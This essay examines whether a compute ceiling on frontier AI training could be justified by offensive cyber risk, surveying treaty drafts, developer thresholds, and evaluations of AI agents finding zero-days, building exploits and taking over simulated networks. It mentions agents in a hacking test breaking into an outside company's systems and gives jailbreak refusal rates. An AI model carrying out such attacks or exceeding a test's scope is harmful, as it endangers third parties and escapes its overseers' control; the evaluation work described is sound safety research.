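# Offensive Cyber Capability as a Target for Limiting Frontier AI Training Compute

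## What a compute ceiling is and what a cyber target would mean

A training-compute ceiling is an agreed limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such limits mainly as a defence against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. AI models have also become good at attacking computers, which is a nearer danger and a second possible reason for a ceiling. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that one of its models could find unknown security flaws and work out attacks on them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Whether governments should agree on a ceiling to prevent that kind of skill depends first on what the ceiling counts, and then on which skill they want to prevent.

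### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them while the model works through a great quantity of text, which software has cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words). The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. For the main phase of training, a standard approximation gives the total:

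C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.67 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^12 operations, or about 10^24 FLOP.

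A training run of 10^24 operations doesn't require much hardware. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training. At that speed, sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, and a thousand would take about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because chips fall well short of their top speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates that such a run would cost around a million dollars.

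The formula does not depend on what the tokens contain, so a model trained on novels can have the same C as one trained on source code and security manuals. This matters a good deal to someone worried about hacking, but hardly at all to someone worried about superintelligence, because that worry is about general ability.

The formula also omits post-training, which follows the main phase, called pre-training. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and train it in particular skills, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Another omission is inference compute, the computation used to run the model after training, which grows when a user lets the model work longer or try a problem many times. Most serious security work also relies on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a plan of work. A ceiling on training compute covers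 neither inference nor scaffolds.

### Why proposals limit compute

MIRI would rather limit capability directly but considers this impractical, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain. A developer chooses N and D and books the chips before training starts, so an inspector can calculate the total compute from the plan. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out other advantages for regulators: compute is quantifiable, officials can verify it after training as well as estimate it beforehand, and the price of a large run keeps small firms and academics out of scope.

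The same paper cautions that compute is an imprecise guide to how harmful a model may be, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of skill. It concludes that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A ceiling relies more heavily on the compute figure, because it forbids a model that exceeds it outright.

Most compute thresholds that governments have adopted or debated impose extra duties on large models without prohibiting them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. The European Union's AI Act and California's later law, SB 53, also use thresholds of this kind. MIRI's proposal would ban training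 above a far lower threshold.

| Training compute | What would happen, or already happens, at that level |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI's proposal: monitoring begins |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's proposal: training above this is prohibited |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53: a model counts as a "frontier model" |

MIRI estimates that two existing models already exceed its limit, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both are open-weight models, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters and anyone can run or retrain them. One reader who replied to MIRI compared its figure with the European and Californian ones and warned of the obvious objection that regulators do not even regard a 10^24 model as frontier. The reader also suspected that the official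 numbers were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out the same two levels in fuller legal text. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. By the formula above, a developer could still train an existing 100-billion-parameter model on about 167 billion more tokens, which could include a lot of security material. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance and hand over their training code. An international agency could then pause a run if monitoring found worrying capabilities. The treaty therefore limits compute but also relies on assessing capabilities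 in the runs it permits.

### A ceiling designed for another purpose

MIRI says it aims to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous AI. The draft treaty defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's limit does not target hacking, and is set below the existing frontier as a precaution because nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI describes the frontier models of the time as not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about.

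MIRI also considers a ceiling meant to stop AI from advancing past its present level at all. Its example is someone worried about job losses, who might want such a ceiling because even small improvements could matter. A ceiling motivated by cyber risk is similar but would have to be stricter if the best models already have the skill that causes concern. It would have to be set below the compute used to train those models, and it would do nothing about copies already in circulation.

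The argument for acting before training also loses some force when the danger is hacking. Creating a superintelligence may itself be the catastrophe, whereas a model that can hack does most of its possible damage after somebody releases it, steals it or points it at a target, which leaves some time to test it first. But testing carries risks too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's own hacking tests broke into the systems of an outside company, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. The break-in did not depend on a public release. Because a model can do harm while its developer is still finding out what it can do, the draft treaty's preference for advance limits makes some sense for hacking too, though the argument is less obviously decisive than it is for superintelligence.

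### Three different skills

"Hacking" covers several activities, and a ceiling aimed at one of them might look quite different from a ceiling aimed at another.

Most accounts of offensive cyber capability begin with finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if the people who could fix it do not know about it. Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a vulnerability, but differ in whether they report it.

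Building an exploit means writing the code or input that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not allow. This is harder than finding the vulnerability, because many flaws can't be exploited in practice and modern software has layers of protection. Defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing quickly, but an exploit is closer to a weapon than a bug report is.

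An intrusion is the whole operation, in which the attacker gets into a network, steals passwords, moves from machine to machine, avoids detection and reaches the data or the controls. OpenAI's account of its Astra model shows how an exploit differs from an intrusion. In one expert-led test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into a serious exploit. Opening a single file let the exploit escape the browser's sandbox (the walled-off area where web content runs) and execute commands on the computer. To turn that into an intrusion, someone still has to get the file opened inside the right organisation and then get from that first machine through the rest of the network.

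A model could be mediocre at finding new flaws and still run a competent intrusion, because many real intrusions begin with a stolen password or an old flaw that the victim never patched, and need no zero-day. The three capabilities are therefore not successive steps that end in intrusion. A ceiling that kept AI from discovering zero-days would not automatically keep it from running intrusions.

### Where developers draw the line

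AI companies have had to define dangerous cyber skill for their own safety policies, and their definitions are the most detailed available. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model has "High" cyber capability if it removes the bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

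A model reaches "Critical", the higher level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that it can invent a new kind of attack and carry it out from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

Because both definitions use "or", a model can qualify by building exploits or by carrying out whole intrusions. For example, OpenAI declared Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold, and the evidence it published concerned finding flaws and building exploits. A treaty that borrowed the word "Critical" would have to specify which of these capabilities it covered.

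The two levels also require strong safeguards at different stages, before release for High capability and during development for Critical capability. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate, but the framework does not permanently prohibit such a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company paused some training in 2026 and then released the model on 3 September.

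The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has compared other companies' thresholds, which differ in wording and in the kind of user they assume. Amazon's threshold concerns helping a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta separates the skills more clearly than OpenAI does. One of its thresholds is the automated compromise of a fully patched corporate network, and another is the discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. Every threshold in the Forum's comparison that mentions discovering vulnerabilities couples it with exploiting them, presumably because discovery alone is what defenders most want from these models.

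The Forum concedes that much of the language is loose. Several thresholds depend on "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and developers have to judge what counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, called the High threshold vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high. Less than seventeen months after the date on the framework, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. If a treaty with a fixed cyber limit takes years to negotiate, models could reach that limit before the treaty is finished.

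### Who has called for a cyber red line

A red line is something that AI systems must never do or never be able to do. The clearest one for hacking comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In their March 2024 statement from Beijing, the scientists said that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Because it covers autonomous attacks and the harm they cause, this red line is closest to a target based on the whole intrusion. The scientists wanted governments to use compute thresholds for registering large models and training runs, rather than as a ceiling.

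The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is looser. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but let them decide what those should be. The organisers' explanatory notes give examples, including the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to attack critical infrastructure. That wording would allow a company to build such an agent as long as it did not release it without controls.

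The strictest text is a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. It would prohibit superintelligence and any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. One of these traits is getting around restrictions to hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The magazine opposes the bill. Its main complaint, which is hard to dismiss, is that the bill would outlaw products already on the market, because the sponsors themselves have said that today's models can do this.

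The precursor list includes hacking as a warning sign of something worse, but the sponsors' own summary treats it as a danger in itself. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. They also want the United States to seek international agreements, but against superintelligence rather than hacking.

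All three texts draw the cyber line at what a system can do, or at what people do with it. The proposals that cap compute are concerned with superintelligence. Even OpenAI's recent call for limits, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), concerns how capable AI becomes relative to people. A ceiling on training compute justified by hacking would have to combine the compute cap from the second group of proposals with the concern about hacking from the first.

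### What the case for such a ceiling has to establish

Linking a compute ceiling to a cyber target requires six claims. If any one fails, strong evidence for the others cannot make up for it.

1. Hacking skill depends on training compute. If it came mostly from specialised data or clever tools, a limit on operations would hit the wrong thing.
2. Nobody can get the skill below the ceiling, whether by retraining a small model on security tasks, by spending more inference compute or by building a better scaffold.
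3. The skill does net harm. Defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws, so it is not enough to show that attackers benefit.
4. The cost is bearable. Operations spent on training a model serve all its abilities at once, and a ceiling would hold back ordinary programming and much other work along with hacking.
5. States will comply, including those whose armed forces and intelligence agencies want the skill for themselves.
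6. Nothing cheaper works as well. The obvious rivals are a capability-triggered halt, which stops training or development when tests find a dangerous skill, and vetted access, which lets developers build the model but gives its strongest security functions only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

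## What AI models can do in vulnerability discovery and intrusion

The cyber case for a compute ceiling depends first on how well AI models can already hack. By late 2026, the best closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) could find unknown flaws in widely used software, write exploits for them and take over a simulated company network without human help. Most of the evidence comes from staged tests, few of which include people trying to stop the attack. Each kind of test also covers only part of an attacker's work, so a model can score well on one and poorly on another.

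### Puzzles with a hidden flag

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, designers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the player has to find and exploit the weakness that leads to it. Evaluators like these tasks because they are easy to mark, since the model either produces the flag or doesn't. A CTF tests vulnerability discovery and exploitation together on a small scale, but provides little evidence about a model's ability to carry out an intrusion.

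Models have quickly improved at capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking skill since 2023. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

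RAND, an American research organisation, found a similar jump when it used the same CTFs in two studies. In the first, novices and more technical users had up to eight hours and could use the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder tasks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the tasks to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands and work through a job on their own. Using two models already on sale to the public, Claude Code solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

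The title goes slightly beyond the evidence, because novices took part only in the chatbot study. The researchers ran the agents themselves and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same. That seems reasonable for the puzzles. But a novice attacking a real organisation would also have to choose a target, find a way to reach it and notice when the agent was going wrong, and the researchers did not test any of this.

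One model also used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could similarly exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Leftovers from one test run can also inflate the next model's score.

### Exploits for known flaws

ExploitBench tests the ability to build exploits. It uses 20 high-severity flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, taken from 13 Chrome releases. To pass, an agent must get code of its own choosing to run on a real build of the browser, according to the security company MindFort. Because the benchmark's designers already know the flaws, a good score is mainly evidence of skill at building exploits and much weaker evidence of skill at finding flaws.

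GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with a Critical rating, scored 100% on ExploitBench. Its predecessor had scored 78.5%, according to Goryachev, who writes about AI for businesses. But noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical commentary on the release, reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder benchmark.

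The gap has at least two plausible explanations. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, from patches and published analyses, or the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the danger, because attackers gain most from flaws that many people have not yet patched. Even 39% is not reassuring, because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

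### Attempts on real software

The hardest tests of vulnerability discovery use current products with no planted flaws. Irregular, which measures AI models' offensive cyber skills, worked with OpenAI to run such a test on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives the model off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security goal that testers can verify. Some challenges require a zero-day, and others require exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

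Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released in July, solved 34, or 15%. Irregular sorts the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty people expected of the challenges does not match the models' results very well. Sol did about equally well on Easy and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. This makes it risky to predict results on the Elite challenges from their expected difficulty, though so far neither model has solved any of them.

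While attempting these challenges, Astra found several zero-days. One, in a widely deployed open-source database system, let the model run commands on the server and reach its data. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a further flaw to escape the sandbox. On an up-to-date mobile device, the model found a way for an app with read-only access to text messages to change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to those responsible for the products. It concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

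### Whole attacks on simulated networks

None of these tests requires a model to carry out a long operation across many machines. That was one reason AISI began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to complete a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) criticised CTFs as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who monitor a network. Of all the tests, ranges come closest to measuring intrusion, because the model has to plan, string many actions together and recover when something fails.

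AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company, in which the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI deliberately left a vulnerable route through it. The route has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers group the steps into nine milestones to give models credit for partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

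Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, which The Decoder, an AI news site, describes as a simulated industrial control system. AISI said this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range.

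AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview, and it finished both ranges. AISI notes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that capability can jump without a new model release. An inspector who had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have underestimated the model.

| Range | Simulated target | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company with a planted route | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 with the newer checkpoint; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
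| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview: none, then 3 of 10 with the newer checkpoint |
| Zero Energy | Company with stronger security and no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 that finished; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Zero Energy, the newest and hardest of the three, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models found attack paths that AISI had not intentionally included. One further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

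The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to coverage that contrasted this run with the five months AISI needed to build the range, because building a test is a different task from passing it and the useful comparison would be with human attackers.

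AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It called this "original and experimental security research". The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation.

Zero Energy had automated security controls, and AISI followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might proceed. But no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 points out, this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

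AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that they can take over a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version of the range.

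The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 AI models on a live network, with and without a stolen employee credential. It says it scored them using network traffic and machine logs, ignoring the models' own claims. With the credential, Anthropic's Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt, and three other models also took full control of the network. Without it, only Mythos succeeded, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. As the headline suggests, the ranking also depended heavily on the scaffold, the software used to run the models.

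GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy makes the change between July and September look more abrupt than it probably was. A single range gives a nearly pass-or-fail result, and Thesis9 records AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which uses ten multi-stage attack scenarios, shows a more gradual but still large improvement over about two months. Sol's average success rate was 27% and GPT-6 Astra's was 59%, and Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

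### How fast the skill is growing

Test scores are hard to compare across years because evaluators move to a new test once models have mastered the old one. Evaluators try to get around this by using time horizons. They measure or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run a model on all the tasks, and work out how its success rate changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model may work on them for only minutes.

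If the horizon grows exponentially, a single number describes its pace:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 if the doubling time is eight months, and about 5.9 if it is 4.7 months.

The method comes from METR, a nonprofit that uses it for software engineering tasks. In June 2025, Peters (2025) applied it to hacking tasks from five benchmarks. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Each model had one attempt per task, which probably lowered the measured horizon.

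Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's finding that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. This 360-fold increase equals about eight and a half doublings in seven years, which fits the 9.8-month rate.

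The two studies' results should not be combined into a single trend. A rise from six minutes to three hours within about a year would be thirtyfold, whereas a doubling time of 5.7 months implies about a fourfold rise. Differences in tasks and set-up probably explain much of the gap. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the token budget from two million to ten million per task.

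AISI's main estimates use a stricter success rate of 80% and a budget of 2.5 million tokens. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

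The estimate for February is fairly robust to the choice of models, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. The tasks are also self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, so the horizon doesn't directly measure how well a model handles a whole intrusion.

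The larger problem is that the tasks are now too easy for the newest models. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. A time horizon calculated from such results is little more than a guess, because no task is long enough to show where the models begin to fail.

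Someone negotiating a ceiling would want to know how far the skill will have advanced by the time the ceiling takes effect, but estimates from the studies differ widely. Over three years, a doubling time of 9.8 months would multiply the horizon by about 13, and one of 4.7 months would multiply it by about 200. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. All the estimates show the skill growing fast, but they can't support a precise forecast.

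### Alarms, defenders and hardened targets

Real attackers usually have to avoid detection, and the evidence is thinnest on whether models can do this. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, models were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. Zero Energy had no security team, so its results also provide little evidence about stealth. Irregular tested evasion separately, and it was the only skill that barely improved, with success rates of 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. Between the same two models, the success rate for exploitation and vulnerability research rose from 85% to 100% on Irregular's short, well-defined tasks.

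GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice and stop it. But many organisations have no such team. For a small business with nobody watching its network at night, the conditions in AISI's ranges may be fairly realistic. AISI had already said in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access.

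Testers also seem to disagree about how well models do against strong defences. OpenAI's definition of Critical includes carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against "hardened targets". AISI considers its Zero Energy results evidence that the Astra models can do this. Those results add an intrusion test to OpenAI's own evidence about zero-days and exploits. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI and Irregular can both be right if a hardened target can be anything from a carefully configured network with no active defenders to the best-protected systems in the world.

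AISI ran Zero Energy without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so ordinary customers should not expect the same help. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results without safeguards are a poor guide to how much harm the public version will cause, but they are more relevant to a ceiling, because a ceiling limits what a model is able to do and a thief who stole the model could try to remove its refusals.

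Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, notes that sceptics of alarming benchmark scores also point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but whose launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate directly into damage. It is weaker evidence that the models lack the skill, because safeguards, defenders' own use of AI and a shortage of capable attackers could each have limited the damage.

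## Why hacking skill rises with general coding ability

The evidence indicates that a strong programming model picks up a lot of hacking skill from ordinary training, and that security training adds more. A compute ceiling would reliably limit hacking skill only if it came from the general ability that a large training run produces, above all the ability to write and repair software, rather than from security training.

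### The work the two skills share

Programmers spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote. To fix a fault in it, they read until they understand what the program should do, then trace data from where it enters to where it causes trouble. They run the program to test a guess, and if the guess is wrong, they print extra information or use a debugger, which pauses a program and shows what is in its memory. Vulnerability researchers do the same work to find an input that would cause a failure, whereas programmers usually want to know why an ordinary input causes one.

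*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used the model to search for vulnerabilities. Most of the procedure would be familiar to any programmer. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, start Claude Code and ask it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies possible flaws and runs the program to check them, adding debugging code where that helps. It outputs either a report with a demonstration exploit or a statement that it found nothing. To save effort, the researchers first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet might get a 5.

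An intrusion also requires the everyday skills of a system administrator, such as typing commands, reading error messages, connecting to other machines and writing short scripts. AI companies teach models these skills for commercial reasons. Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection, is a typical case. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes separate datasets for competitive programming, software engineering and terminal use (work through typed commands). Reflection then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on the same subjects and on general tool use. A company that trains a model to be a good coding agent therefore teaches it much of what a hacking agent needs, even if the training includes no security exercises.

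Coding agents and hacking agents must also both keep to a long plan. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of such jobs. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 98% it finishes 67%. A modest gain in general reliability can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new skill. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a good agent can go back and try again.

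### A missing length check

Imagine a small program that receives visitors' names over a network. It sets aside room for 64 characters. Each message begins with a number that gives the length of the name, and the name follows:

    n = the length stated in the message
    copy n characters into the space for the name (room for 64)

A visitor with a 12-character name causes no trouble. If someone sends 200 characters and states that length, the program copies all 200, and the last 136 overwrite whatever it keeps next in memory. A careful reader finds the flaw by noticing that n comes from outside, following it to the copying step and seeing that nothing compares it with 64. Sending an overlong name and watching the program crash would confirm the suspicion. The repair is one line, placed before the copy:

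    if n is greater than 64, reject the message

A maintainer and an attacker do the same work until the program crashes. The maintainer is nearly finished after adding the line, but the attacker still has to learn what is stored beyond the 64 characters, choose what to overwrite it with so that the program does something useful to them, and get past modern systems' protections. Few ordinary programmers ever do this. General coding ability should therefore bring skill at finding flaws before skill at exploiting them.

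Mythos Preview found a related but much subtler mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The 27-year-old flaw was in the code for TCP, the standard method computers use to check that data has arrived. The receiver reports which ranges of bytes it has received, and OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This was harmless by itself, but Carlini and colleagues explain that the model combined it with a second bug and with the way computer integers wrap around, like a car's odometer, when they get too large. An implausible starting value could then pass two comparisons that should never both be true, which crashed the machine. The attack required knowledge of a network protocol, linked lists and integer arithmetic, all of which programmers learn for other purposes.

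Two other flaws that Mythos Preview found show that exploiting a flaw can be harder than finding it. The researchers believe that a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-handling program, would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview also found a way to write outside the permitted memory in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but it could not build a working exploit from that flaw.

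### Evidence that the skills rise together

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues write that its abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. They are in a position to know how the company trained it, and their claim fits the shared work described above. But the claim covers only what Anthropic intended. The coding tasks may still have included some security exercises, and we can't infer from the claim how well the model would have hacked without them.

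In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, the largest change was in exploitation. A month before announcing the model, Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

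In another test, the researchers ran models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model caused on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes in the two mildest tiers and never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in those tiers and took full control ten times. We would expect this pattern if exploits are long chains of steps and the model had become more reliable at each step, but practice on security tasks could also produce it.

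Time horizons allow a comparison over a longer period. AISI estimated that they doubled every 4.7 months for hacking tasks, and calculated from METR's results that they doubled every 4.2 months for software engineering. The gap is small given the uncertainties, which include a slightly different selection of models.

Similar growth rates are limited evidence that hacking skill depends on coding ability, because better chips, larger training runs and longer reasoning improve many skills at once. The skill levels also differed. The hacking horizon in mid-2025 was six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. Part of this gap probably arose because the human times for some hacking tasks came from elite competition teams. Hacking may also be less forgiving, because a wrong step in an exploit often produces no useful error message.

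A more direct approach is to ask whether the models that program best also hack best. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, published scores for seven models on two hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench. It tested the same models on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The scores give these correlation coefficients, where 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 would mean no linear relation:

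| Hacking benchmark | With software repair | With science questions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Cybench | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Hacking scores correlate more closely with coding scores than with scientific knowledge, as the shared-work explanation predicts. The table supports a link between the skills, but seven models are far too few to measure its strength. Without the weakest model, the correlation between Cybench and software repair falls from 0.74 to 0.45, while the correlation between CVE-Bench and software repair barely changes, at 0.85.

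### The case for security training

The rival explanation for Mythos Preview's hacking skill is that Anthropic trained it to hack by adding attack and defence tasks to its reinforcement learning. The evidence is circumstantial, based on the pattern of scores and how such training usually works, but the explanation is worth taking seriously.

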